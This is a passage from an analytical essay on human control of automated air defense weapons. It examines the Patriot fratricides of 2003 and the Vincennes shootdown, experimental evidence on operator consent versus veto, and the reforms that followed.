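The nine missiles and two friendly jets make up the 11 engagements by American units in the Army's count, so 18 percent of those engagements were fratricides. Hawley reports that this rate led the general in charge of the Army's air defense center to ask for a study of operator performance. A pilot would care more about the risk per flight, which was two in 41,000. Both rates are based on only two fratricides. The Army's count seems to leave out the missile that a battery fired at nothing on 22 March, unless that battery belonged to another country.

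Much of the evidence remains secret. The Defense Science Board published a summary of a few pages but classified its full report. The board received briefings on separate investigations by the Army's inspector general and the Air Force, and on an extra assessment of the F/A-18 case, but its summary gives only their titles. The Army's boards of inquiry are also classified. Hawley, who read some of their documents, quotes a few phrases, including a complaint about "blind faith in technology." Central Command took more than 20 months to release its F/A-18 summary, which does not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a missile.

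Opening the files might not settle that question. The Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot down White was working that night. Soldiers had complained to him before the war that the recorders kept breaking and spares were scarce.

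## Did short timelines weaken human approval, or did earlier choices?

Lack of time is the obvious explanation for these failures, and there is a reasonable argument behind it:

1. Faster threats leave a crew less time to decide.
2. A person needs some minimum time to give informed consent, meaning consent based on a check of what the target is.
3. When a threat leaves less time than that, commanders replace consent with a veto so that the system can still fire.
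4. Using a veto also takes time, so as the window keeps shrinking, the person who holds the veto ends up merely present.

If this is right, crews lost control of their weapons because missiles got faster, and better decisions by the services would have changed little.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that makes these steps more precise. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator gets a limited time to veto it. At level 7, the computer acts and then tells the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5, and its automatic mode is nominally at level 6. But if the crew can't find a mistake and stop the shot in time, the system is in practice working at level 7.

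Even critics of Patriot's automatic mode accept that short timelines make computer support necessary. Hawley (1994) wrote in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* that time windows were "simply too short to consider any other approach." But a computer that supports a decision can still wait for a person to approve it, and the same report calls rapid interaction between operators and computer essential.

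### Slow aircraft, fast deadlines

The crews' deadlines in these cases came from what they believed the aircraft were. Ballistic missiles and supersonic sea-skimmers do leave very little time, but none of the aircraft shot down was that fast. Flight 655 was flying at about 385 knots, and the two military jets were returning from missions.

Suppose a track appears 40 km from a battery. An anti-radiation missile averaging 0.7 km per second would arrive in 57 seconds, while a jet at 0.25 km per second would take 160. (These speeds are invented, but the real ones would give a similar pattern.) If the track is a jet and the crew accepts the label "missile", the crew loses 103 seconds in which it could have found the mistake. The crew could notice that the object is too slow for a missile, but only if someone checks its speed, and in the F/A-18 case nobody did before the launch.

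Accounts differ on how long the crew had in the Tornado incident. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, while Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than 10 seconds. He gives this figure in a passage on ballistic missiles and doesn't say when he starts counting, so both could be right if he meant only the final stage. The British figure is probably more reliable because it comes from an inquiry into this incident. The difference matters because a crew might get a question answered in a minute but not in 10 seconds.

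### How long does informed consent take?

The minimum time for informed consent depends heavily on what the person has to do to check the target, although the argument treats it as fixed. On the Vincennes, two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have shown that the report of a descent was false, and the captain had almost four minutes. In 2003 the officers of Alpha Battery needed only to examine the flight data before deciding not to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was worse off, because they could learn little more from their own equipment unless they waited for the computer to reclassify the target.

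Practice also affects whether a crew has enough time. If a practiced crew needs 20 seconds to check a track and an unpracticed one needs 60 (these numbers are also invented), a 45-second window is long enough only for the practiced crew. The unpracticed crew can still press the button in time, but it can't know much about what it is approving.

In his 1994 report, Hawley warned that operators who hand tasks to a computer lose track of the situation and, over months or years, lose their skills. When something goes wrong, they are slower to notice and decide. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley interprets the panic as operators rushing to catch up with what the system has been doing. So they spend part of that minute on work that a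 more involved operator would already have done.

This makes the timeline argument partly circular. Commanders automate because people are too slow, and automation then makes people slower.

### Patriot's automatic mode, 1984 to 2003

Patriot crews' use of the automatic mode does not quite fit the idea that short timelines drive out human approval. If short timelines were the cause, crews would have adopted the mode when they faced fast missiles and kept it for as long as the missiles were a threat.

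The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, mainly to defend against aircraft, and told crews not to use the automatic mode, though some in the Army had wanted it to be the normal mode. According to Hawley, Patriot had the mode partly because the logic was available from Safeguard, and partly because a largely automatic defense might be useful in some Cold War situations. So the Army had the automatic mode before it had the mission that later justified it.

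Patriot gained that mission through upgrades that began in 1988 and gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. The argument that short timelines weakened human approval is strongest for this mission. Hawley himself thinks these engagements need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides.

Crews first used the new ability in the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, computers directed the Patriot batteries' responses early in the air war, and soldiers had no role in deciding whether to fire. Batteries in the Kuwait theater began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before Iraq's first missile attack there. Stray signals from American radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars were entering through the open back of Patriot's radar, and the software classified them as missiles. The department's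 researchers counted 20 false detections. The batteries fired 22 or 24 interceptors at them, depending on the estimate.

The units then changed to what the Department of Defense calls a manual mode, in which operators decided when to fire. This was presumably the semi-automatic mode, since Patriot had no fully manual one. The department cites a 24 January Army summary on the engagement modes. The department's researchers found no evidence that Patriots engaged false targets after 23 January.

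This episode is the best available test of the claim that short timelines force militaries to drop human approval. Iraq kept launching the same kind of missile, so the crews had no more time than before, yet the Army returned the firing decision to them. Patriots were still engaging Scuds over Riyadh on 25 and 26 January. The change may not be what ended the false shots, because the Army was also correcting the software and putting makeshift shrouds on the radars at about the same time. A heavier attack might have made individual decisions impractical, but human approval was evidently possible against at least some ballistic missiles.

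By contrast, Hawley and colleagues write that Patriot fought both Gulf wars in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode." They may be describing the opening days, or units that didn't switch. The Department of Defense account of the January switch is more convincing because one of its sources is an Army document from that week.

The Army does not seem to have treated the false shots as a warning. Hawley writes that the Army came out of the war "very full of itself" about Patriot, despite anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. In Hawley's account, this self-congratulation led to complacency and then to reliance on the automatic mode.

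The success behind this confidence was in doubt almost from the start. According to PBS, the Army first claimed success rates of 80 percent in Saudi Arabia and 50 percent in Israel, then lowered them to 70 and 40. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only 9 percent of engagements. Good evidence was scarce, so the other 91 percent did not necessarily fail. Even the celebrated first intercept, on 18 January, was a response to a false alarm, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day*.

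During the war, the Los Angeles Times' *Patriots Apparently Doing Flawlessly but Saudis Silent* mentioned a Saudi government statement that a technical error had launched two Patriots in Riyadh.

In 1992 Hawley was working on another air defense project at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defense school. He had read the research on how people work with automated systems and thought the Army was heading for trouble. His conversations with the developers of Patriot and its training "got nowhere," so he wrote a paper summarizing the research and applying it to air defense. The Army did not act on it. Twelve years later, a senior member of the team investigating the shoot-downs told him that the paper had "predicted everything" that happened to Patriot in the war.

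That remark is hard to check because Hawley reports it himself and the 1992 paper was unpublished. The 2005 version has two more authors and cites later research. In his 1994 report, nine years before the war, Hawley gave the central warnings about lost awareness and fading skills. The warnings were good, and the Army ignored them, but nobody was offering it a complete solution. Hawley acknowledged in the same report, though later accounts tend to leave this out, that researchers did not know how to keep operators meaningfully involved without giving up some of automation's benefits or introducing new kinds of error.

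After 1991 the Army also shortened operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced people. Hawley gives no figures for these changes. Even without them, the Army's practice of moving soldiers between jobs would have been a problem. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, says that it takes several years of full-time work to become competent in such a job, and that Army personnel rules made it hard to keep anyone in one for that long.

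Hawley also criticizes his own profession, human factors, whose specialists were supposed to catch such problems and mostly didn't. When he reviewed about 20 years of human-factors assessments of Patriot, he found no mention of the Vincennes, even though that disaster was well known in his field and the two systems had much in common. Evaluators had tended to dismiss operators' mistakes in tests as training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed.

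So by 2003, crews were routinely using the automatic mode. Limiting it to ballistic missiles didn't protect the F/A-18, because the computer reported a ballistic missile when the only real object in the area was a jet. The rule for the fastest threats then applied.

Habits meant for fast missiles also affected the decision to fire on the Tornado, even though a person probably authorized that shot. The crew had trained to react fast, which suited a barrage of missiles but was a poor way to deal with one ambiguous track in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Preparing for the fastest threat had shaped how crews handled slower ones, even in the mode that required their consent.

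### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, to explain how Patriot had reached this point. The team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading documents from the official inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. Hawley and his colleagues then built a causal model of the years leading up to the incidents, because Vane did not want another reconstruction of the incidents themselves.

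The model starts with "undisciplined automation," in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators without finding out whether people can do it. Patriot's developers assumed, without testing, that operators would make up for the computer's known weakness in classifying tracks.

Operators might have coped better if their training had covered the faults already found in tests, but the Army's culture encouraged faith in the technology. Crews practiced rote drills in which they succeeded by carrying out the steps quickly. Passing such a drill shows that a crew can operate the equipment but is little evidence that it can tell when the equipment is wrong. Passing may also give the crew a false sense of being ready for combat.

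Finally, the Army put inexperienced people in key positions at the batteries' control stations and battalion headquarters. The model's last step before the shoot-downs is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checks the situation calls for.

Hawley does not include short decision time among the causes in his description of the model, though he discusses it elsewhere in the same report. This omission is a weakness, because an undertrained crew with half an hour to decide would probably have asked someone else.

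The model also works backward from two disasters. The same training and culture also produced the crews that engaged all nine threatening Iraqi missiles and the officers of Alpha Battery, who held their fire. The model is therefore better at explaining why such mistakes had become likely than why the particular crews in the two disasters made them. Hawley more or less agrees, saying that his field can predict the kinds of error people will make very well, but their timing and number only very weakly.

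### Two false alarms in 41,000 flights

Automatic fire can look safer than it is because, when real targets are rare, a large share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms are false. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles in 2003, during 30 days in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

Suppose the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 20,000 flights, which means it handles 99.995 percent of friendly flights correctly. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise about two false alarms. If it also recognized all nine real missiles, there would be about 11 alarms in total, and roughly 18 percent of them would be false. At one mistake in every 2,000 flights, about 70 percent of the alarms would be false.

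The match with the real record is not evidence, because the error rate was chosen to produce it. The real system probably made many more mistakes. Crews did not fire at most of the false missiles on their screens, so the two shoot-downs include only the errors that led them to fire.

The example now adds a person who reviews each alarm, stops half of the false shots and mistakenly blocks one true shot in twenty. These rates are also illustrative. The second column of the table shows the same friendly traffic with a far heavier attack.

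| | Nine real missiles | 900 real missiles |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 18% | 0.2% |
| False shots the reviewer stops | 1 | 1 |
| True shots the reviewer blocks | 0.45 | 45 |

With nine missiles, the reviewer cuts the share of shots that are false from 18 percent to about 10 percent (1 ÷ 9.55). The reviewer blocks 0.45 shots at missiles for each friendly aircraft saved, and so does more good than harm unless a blocked shot is, on average, more than about 2.2 times as bad as a lost aircraft. It is not obvious whether blocked shots were that harmful in Iraq. A missile with a chemical warhead could have killed far more people than a jet carries, but a missile doesn't always hit its target after a shot is blocked, since another battery may fire at it or it may miss.

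With 900 missiles, the same reviewer blocks 45 true shots to save one aircraft, a trade-off that would be very hard to justify. The automatic protocol made more sense under the conditions in the second column, but the Army used it under those in the first. The Defense Science Board made essentially this criticism when it called Patriot's operating philosophy "a poor match" for the war.

The reviewer's error rates aren't fixed either. If better training and displays reduced the blocked shots to one in a hundred, saving the aircraft would mean blocking 0.09 true shots instead of 0.45. Less time would presumably lead the reviewer to make more errors, though it's hard to say which kind. A hurried reviewer who trusts the computer will approve nearly everything, and one who has stopped trusting it may block too much.

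### Four explanations

Nobody can rerun these incidents with more time or better crews, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where either the available time or the crew quality changed and the other stayed roughly the same.

The timeline argument, applied to commanders, is that the threat made the automatic mode an operational necessity. This has some force because troops near Karbala expected chemical weapons, and a large salvo could have overwhelmed a crew that had to approve every shot. But the switch in 1991 counts against it, as does the rate of engagements in 2003, about one every three days across the whole theater.

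The commanders' response to the Tornado's loss also counts against the explanation that short timelines weakened human approval. They put launchers on standby, which added a human step before every shot. They probably wouldn't have done this if they had thought there was no time for it, though they may have decided that a slower response was worth the risk.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board put more weight on organizational choices. This explanation fits the history best, because the Army's guidance, training and trust in the system changed a great deal between 1984 and 2003, and crews' reliance on the automatic mode changed with them. The Army also had choices during the war. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot after the 1991 war, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first shoot-down until it knew the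 cause. That choice was harder than he suggests, because it would have left troops exposed to missiles.

The case for organizational choice has gaps. No well-trained Patriot force fought in the same war for comparison, and Hawley has a personal stake in the view that the Army should have listened to him. Organizational choice also explains the Vincennes less well. Captain Rogers's reorganized watch and the order to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy were choices made beforehand, but that case had nothing like Patriot's long drift toward automatic fire.

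Hawley also calls the Patriot shoot-downs "normal accidents," a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. As Hawley summarizes it, the characteristics of some systems make unexpected combinations of failures inevitable. This fits the F/A-18 case well, where a false track, launchers on standby, a forgotten mode setting and an ambiguous order combined in a way that nobody seems to have foreseen. It fits the Tornado case less well, because tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and most of the later failures were missing safeguards.

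It is also unclear whether such accidents are inevitable. Hawley himself lists aircraft carrier flight decks and air traffic control among complex operations that have very few disasters. He thinks Patriot units could have learned from them, though he admits this would have been difficult. If he is right, organizations can reduce the hazard that Perrow's theory describes, and the question is again what the Army chose to do about it.

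Individual error explains more of the Vincennes shootdown than of the Patriot shootdowns. The Vincennes's screens showed the correct information, but particular people misread it, misremembered it or didn't look. The crew of the frigate Sides had the same few minutes and reached a better judgment, although they were under less pressure. Different Patriot crews had run into the same kinds of error in exercises and in the war, so replacing one lieutenant or tactical director would not have removed the problem.

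Short time explains why nobody corrected the mistakes before they killed people, which the other three explanations leave out. False labels and bad reports are common in air defense, and most do no harm because someone notices or the aircraft flies past. A few more minutes would probably have saved Flight 655, and another minute might have saved the Tornado. A few seconds to check the track's speed would have been enough to save the F/A-18's pilot. But in two of these cases, a better-prepared crew could also have avoided the mistake in the time it had. The crew that shot down the Tornado is the hardest to judge, since most of what it lacked was equipment and information that others should have provided.

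The clearest failure caused by lack of time may be the missile that a battery fired at nothing on 22 March 2003. The crew had evidently noticed that something was wrong, because they were trying to override the launch, but the missile left before they could finish. But someone had already put the battery in automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, it would not have fired without the crew's approval.

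## Do people catch more errors when they must consent than when they can only veto?

Experiments have not settled this. Automation researchers call requiring a person's approval "management by consent" and allowing only a veto "management by exception", and few have compared the two directly in a task with a deadline. One early comparison favored consent, a follow-up by some of the same researchers found no difference, and a third experiment was too small to be conclusive. There is stronger evidence that hurried people miss mistakes even when they must approve each action.

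### Two ways that consent could help

Requiring consent could stop more wrong shots by making operators look harder and notice more mistakes. It could also stop wrong shots because operators fail to approve them in time, but that doesn't count as catching an error.

Let d be the share of mistakes that an operator notices in time, and a the chance that an operator who has noticed nothing wrong approves the shot. Then the share of wrong shots that go ahead is:

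under veto: 1 − d

under consent: (1 − d) × a

Suppose operators notice half of the mistakes under either arrangement, and approve 90 percent of the shots that look fine to them. A veto then lets 50 percent of the wrong shots through and consent lets 45 percent through. Consent also blocks 10 percent of the correct shots, so the gain is small and has a price. If having to consent also raised the share of mistakes noticed to 70 percent, only 27 percent of the wrong shots would go ahead. The case for consent as a way of catching errors therefore depends mostly on whether it raises d. (These numbers are invented.)

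### Supervising several drones

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared consent with a time-limited veto by having people supervise up to four simulated drones. Van Dijk and de Reus, of the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, report that consent worked better and produced the best ratings of situation awareness, the operators' grasp of what was going on. But Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference.

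Cummings and Mitchell ran their own experiment with 12 people, a mix of students and military personnel with an average age of 26. Each person trained for up to two hours, then spent two half-hour sessions directing four simulated drones against air-defense targets. Each group of three had a different kind of computer support. In one group, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself, but the operator could veto this using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. The other nine people armed and fired the weapons themselves. Three of them worked from a table of text, three from a colored timeline, and three from the timeline plus the computer's suggestions for rescheduling attacks when it predicted a busy period.

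The study tested error-catching in a fairly realistic way. Now and then a text message canceled a target, and an operator who missed the message could destroy the target anyway. Across all the groups, people destroyed seven canceled targets in the session with many unexpected events and one in the quieter session. Each person had nominally three chances to make this mistake in the busy session and two in the quiet one, so the error rate was clearly higher under the heavier workload, at roughly 19 percent (7 ÷ 36) compared with 4 percent (1 ÷ 24).

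The effect of the form of control is much harder to see. The group with a veto destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups with timelines. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias, in which operators were content to let the computer fire without checking it against the latest orders. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the group with the text table also did worse than the timeline groups. The three people in that group fired every weapon themselves, so complacency about automatic fire can't explain their mistakes.

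One result does support the suspicion of automation bias. The operators with a veto had less to do and scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though this difference was only borderline significant. They had time to check the orders and a good picture of the situation, yet they still let the computer attack canceled targets.

A study of this size could have missed even a large effect. Suppose the true rate of uncaught errors was 20 percent under consent and 30 percent under veto. By the usual formula, an experimenter who wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference would need this many chances to err under each arrangement:

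7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

At five chances per person, that means 58 people in each group, and probably more, because one person's errors tend to resemble each other. Cummings and Mitchell had three people in each group.

They also conclude that their results conflict with Ruff's, because the group that received suggestions, the setting they considered closest to consent, had the worst overall score. The conflict may not be real, because the suggestions concerned the timetable and not whether to fire, and the group did badly mainly because its members kept asking for later deadlines, which added to their work. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a laboratory study of a dynamic control task, people who generated options jointly with a computer also did worse than either people or the computer alone. Both results suggest that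 the way a computer offers advice can hurt performance, but neither is much of a test of asking a person to approve a shot.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a later experiment for the US Air Force in which people took longer to choose drone routes when automation was high, because they spent time verifying an aid they knew to be imperfect. Checking is sensible when choosing a drone route, but an air defense crew with 11 seconds may not have time to both check and fire.

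In two further experiments, people did better when two consecutive tasks had the same level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to people acting on a false belief about how the automation was set. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in April 2003 made this kind of mistake, with far worse consequences. The Aegis arrangement, in which one kind of track may need consent while another does not, could lead to the same kind of mistake.

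### Airline pilots who approved the wrong thing

The best-known study of consent under time pressure, *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), had no veto condition. In it, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them clearances, which are instructions about route, height and speed. Every descent was designed so that a clearance either had incompatible goals or was carried out inappropriately by the aircraft's automation.

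The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when time was short. Time pressure made their consent worse even though their formal power to refuse stayed the same. They were qualified professionals in a familiar type of aircraft, which makes the result more worrying than a similar one from students. The experiment, reported in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), also varied other factors, including the type of conflict and whether the display used graphics or text.

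Pilots were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) gives an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a paper for the Air Force's staff college. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent, on the assumption that the pilot will want a new approach. A pilot who has only moved to a parallel runway still needs those limits. But pilots check for the change they asked for, so they confirm the new runway and don't notice that the limits are gone.

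People may miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page containing the necessary information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. A rule requiring them to look at the screen before approving would not have helped them.

Too much trust in machines doesn't explain these failures by itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation. The result for controllers makes sense, since people tend not to check a source they consider reliable. Captain Rogers relied on his adviser in much the same way. The result for automation is odd, because one might expect distrustful pilots to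 check more. Perhaps the pilots who distrusted the system understood it least, and so had little idea what to look for.

Doing part of the work by hand also seems to help people notice mistakes. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, some pilots had equipment that loaded each clearance directly into the flight computer. They knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they intervened late or tried to fix an autopilot that wasn't broken. Entering the new altitude by hand gives a pilot an extra chance to compare it with the current one. How much work a person does before approving may therefore matter as much as the approval itself.

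### When should someone with a veto step in?

Someone with a veto has to decide when to use it as well as whether the system is wrong. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They prepared working controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a future system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The participants then worked together to resolve simulated incidents such as radio failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

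If the controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence to justify it and took on extra work, but if they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a worsening situation. Alarms did not solve the problem, because an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late. Requiring consent avoids the difficulty of deciding when to step in, because someone who must approve an action knows when the decision is due. This evidence is about how people reason, though, and does not compare error rates.

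Dekker and Woods also mention a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there could see little of what the automatic system was doing and did not know how it would respond if they intervened, so they often let problems grow. The same doubt could affect a missile crew that sees a strange track and thinks the computer may be about to reclassify it.

Three effects probably make errors even harder to catch for a person who mostly watches. Attention fades when little happens. Olson describes an inverted U in which people do poorly when they are either underworked or overloaded, and an air defense crew can go from one extreme to the other within a minute. People under time pressure also use less of the available information, give more weight to the few sources they consider most important, and tend to stick to one strategy.

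The third effect is the time an operator needs to work out what is going on. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) models how many drones one person can supervise. Including delays from lost situation awareness cut the estimate by 36 percent, even in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

A 1995 accident gives some idea of how long people can take to notice an error. The crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected clearance for a quicker approach and entered "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo. In the flight computer, "R" selected a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned almost completely around. According to Olson, the crew needed nearly a minute to realize they were flying the wrong way. The aircraft hit a mountain. By comparison, the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the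 Tornado had about a minute for their entire decision.

### The Navy's tests after the Vincennes

After the loss of Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers tested ways to help a ship's officers make better decisions while leaving the decisions to them.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) began by watching experienced officers use existing equipment in simulated coastal operations. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* lists the officers' mistakes. They mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario despite new information. These mistakes resemble those proposed in theories about the Vincennes. The list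 can't prove which theory is right, but it makes all of them more believable, because trained officers made these mistakes even without the danger of combat.

The researchers also found that officers assessed a situation mostly by matching it to something familiar. About 87 percent of the exchanges of information in that work involved this matching, and only 12 percent involved building an explanation for events that didn't fit. People under pressure rely on matching because it is quick, but it fails when an airliner resembles the attack they expect.

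The prototype display was designed for both kinds of thinking. One panel plotted a track's altitude and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it.

Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. Each scenario had many ambiguous tracks in a short time. With the prototype, the teams picked out significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through, but not near the end, when the threats were presumably obvious. They were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They issued about as many warnings with the prototype as without it, and spent less time asking each other to repeat or clarify a track's speed, altitude or identity.

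These results are encouraging, but they concern attention and timely defense. The officers rated the panel of evidence highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but those ratings are opinions rather than a count of wrong shots. Morrison and colleagues also had no veto condition, so their results show how to improve a human decision but not whether consent is better than a veto.

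Other TADMUS experiments found that training also improved performance under stress. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith set out a plan to combine training with the new displays. Eight six-person teams with the displays and about five and a half hours of training would face the same four Persian Gulf scenarios as eight teams with ordinary equipment. They mention that getting raters to agree on a team's score had been a major challenge. Scoring an exercise requires judging whether a warning was late or a decision reasonable.

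### AI advice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently moved from studying automatic weapons to studying AI advice, which a person is free to ignore. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than the public did and were less prone to automation bias.

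Military education may be the reason, as Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest. But the public was surveyed earlier, so the cadets may have had more experience with AI by the time they took part. People who commit to an answer before they see the advice, as in this task, are also probably harder to sway than a Patriot crew, whose screen shows the computer's label from the start. And a cadet taking a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit is under a different kind of pressure from an officer who believes a missile is coming.

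The same paper presents the Vincennes as a case of people wrongly rejecting a computer's judgment, and incorrectly states that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as an airliner. The crew overlooked good data, but Aegis had made no such identification for them to overrule.

Emergency medicine is a closer match for the time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers from six health systems made decisions about simulated emergencies online. They were more likely to be right when an AI system gave them both a summary of the information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. Giving recommendations involved a trade-off between accuracy and time, and providers disagreed sharply about whether they wanted recommendations at all. So advice can improve hurried decisions on average, but this doesn't show how often people catch the advice when it is wrong.

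*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) is closer to air defense. Participants judged whether simulated objects were threats at four workloads, using a decision tree that, if followed perfectly, would correctly flag 87 percent of real threats and wrongly flag 4.6 percent of harmless objects. The researchers measured how accuracy changed with workload to decide which cases a computer should refer to people. They kept data from 18 participants and discarded anyone who had completed less than 55 percent of the tasks. That is reasonable for estimating accuracy, but it removes the people whom the deadline overwhelmed, who would still be on watch in a real control room.

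### Errors that almost never happen

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Operators of a more accurate system are therefore likely to miss a larger share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer.

One likely reason is that operators of a reliable system rarely see it make a mistake. If a system is wrong once in five recommendations, an operator who reviews 50 is almost certain to encounter an error. If it is wrong once in a hundred, there is a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that all 50 are correct, and at once in a thousand the chance is 95 percent. An operator who has seen only correct recommendations has learned that checking is a waste of time and has had no practice in recognizing mistakes.

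Laboratory studies can hardly reproduce how rarely a real crew meets an error that matters. In the drone experiment, each person faced about five canceled targets within an hour, while a Patriot crew might wait months for one false track that matters. Volunteers who meet frequent errors are probably more alert than a real crew after months of quiet. But they also have only a couple of hours of training instead of a career, and nobody will die if they are careless. It's unclear which of these differences has the larger effect, so the error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to the rates in the field.

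Whatever advantage consent has is probably also smaller when errors are rare. As approval becomes routine, *a* in the earlier formula approaches 1, so the share of wrong shots that consent lets through, (1 − *d*) × *a*, approaches the share that a veto lets through, 1 − *d*, unless having to press the button still makes the operator look.

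## What was changed after the shoot-downs, and did the failures stop?

The failures did not stop. In December 2024, 36 years after an Aegis cruiser shot down Flight 655, the crew of another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet returning to its carrier. The Army changed Patriot's software, command posts and training after 2003, but crews testing the changes still made errors much like the ones in Iraq. It is harder to say whether the reforms made wrong shots less common, because in both 1988 and 2003 the danger faded within weeks, too soon to judge the changes.

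### The Navy after 1988

When Defense Secretary Carlucci released the findings on Flight 655 in August 1988, he promised several changes. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Navy would modify the displays that show critical information about approaching targets and give Aegis operators psychological tests for combat readiness.

The display change addressed the inability of the large screens on the Vincennes to show altitude. But it would have helped only someone who checked the altitude, and the air-warfare adviser had not used the correct altitude on his own screen. The psychological tests make sense if stress caused the false reports of a descent, but they would not fix a confusing track number. Neither change addressed how Captain Rogers had reorganized his watch.

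The easiest reform to carry out was probably General Crist's instruction to stop assuming that every track from Iran was an enemy, because it needed only a new order. It is less clear how much of the rest reached the fleet. In the Navy's TADMUS experiments of the mid-1990s, officers using existing equipment still misremembered whether aircraft were climbing or descending, and the panel that plotted a track's altitude over time was still a prototype. Adding a plain altitude figure to the large displays would have been much simpler, so ships may have had that sooner.

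The Navy has not shot down another airliner since, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Iran and Iraq were due to begin a cease-fire the day after Carlucci's announcement, so American crews near Bandar Abbas soon had far less reason to fire.

### Taking the decision away from Patriot crews

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Army's Patriot units, made the quickest change after the 2003 shoot-downs. After the loss of the F/A-18, it denied the units authority to engage anything, even in self-defense. According to Hawley, a battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically approved the shot. He thinks this in effect "took Patriot out of the fight," because there is often too little time to ask for approval when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot crews did not fire again in that war and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came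 for them to shoot at. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

The restriction might well have saved both jets. The rules allowed the shot that killed the Tornado's crew as self-defense, and an air controller who knew the returning aircraft's route could have refused permission to fire. But the same restriction could have let a real missile through. In the 110 seconds estimated earlier for a short-range missile, a battery crew might manage one call for permission, but not a separate call for each missile in a salvo. No missiles came, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have let any through.

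The lack of shoot-downs in the following weeks doesn't show that the restriction was needed either. Suppose half of the war's 41,000 coalition flights came after the F/A-18 was lost, and that nothing had changed. At the war's average of one shoot-down per 20,500 flights, there would still have been a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of no shoot-downs in the second half.

### Putting a person back in the loop

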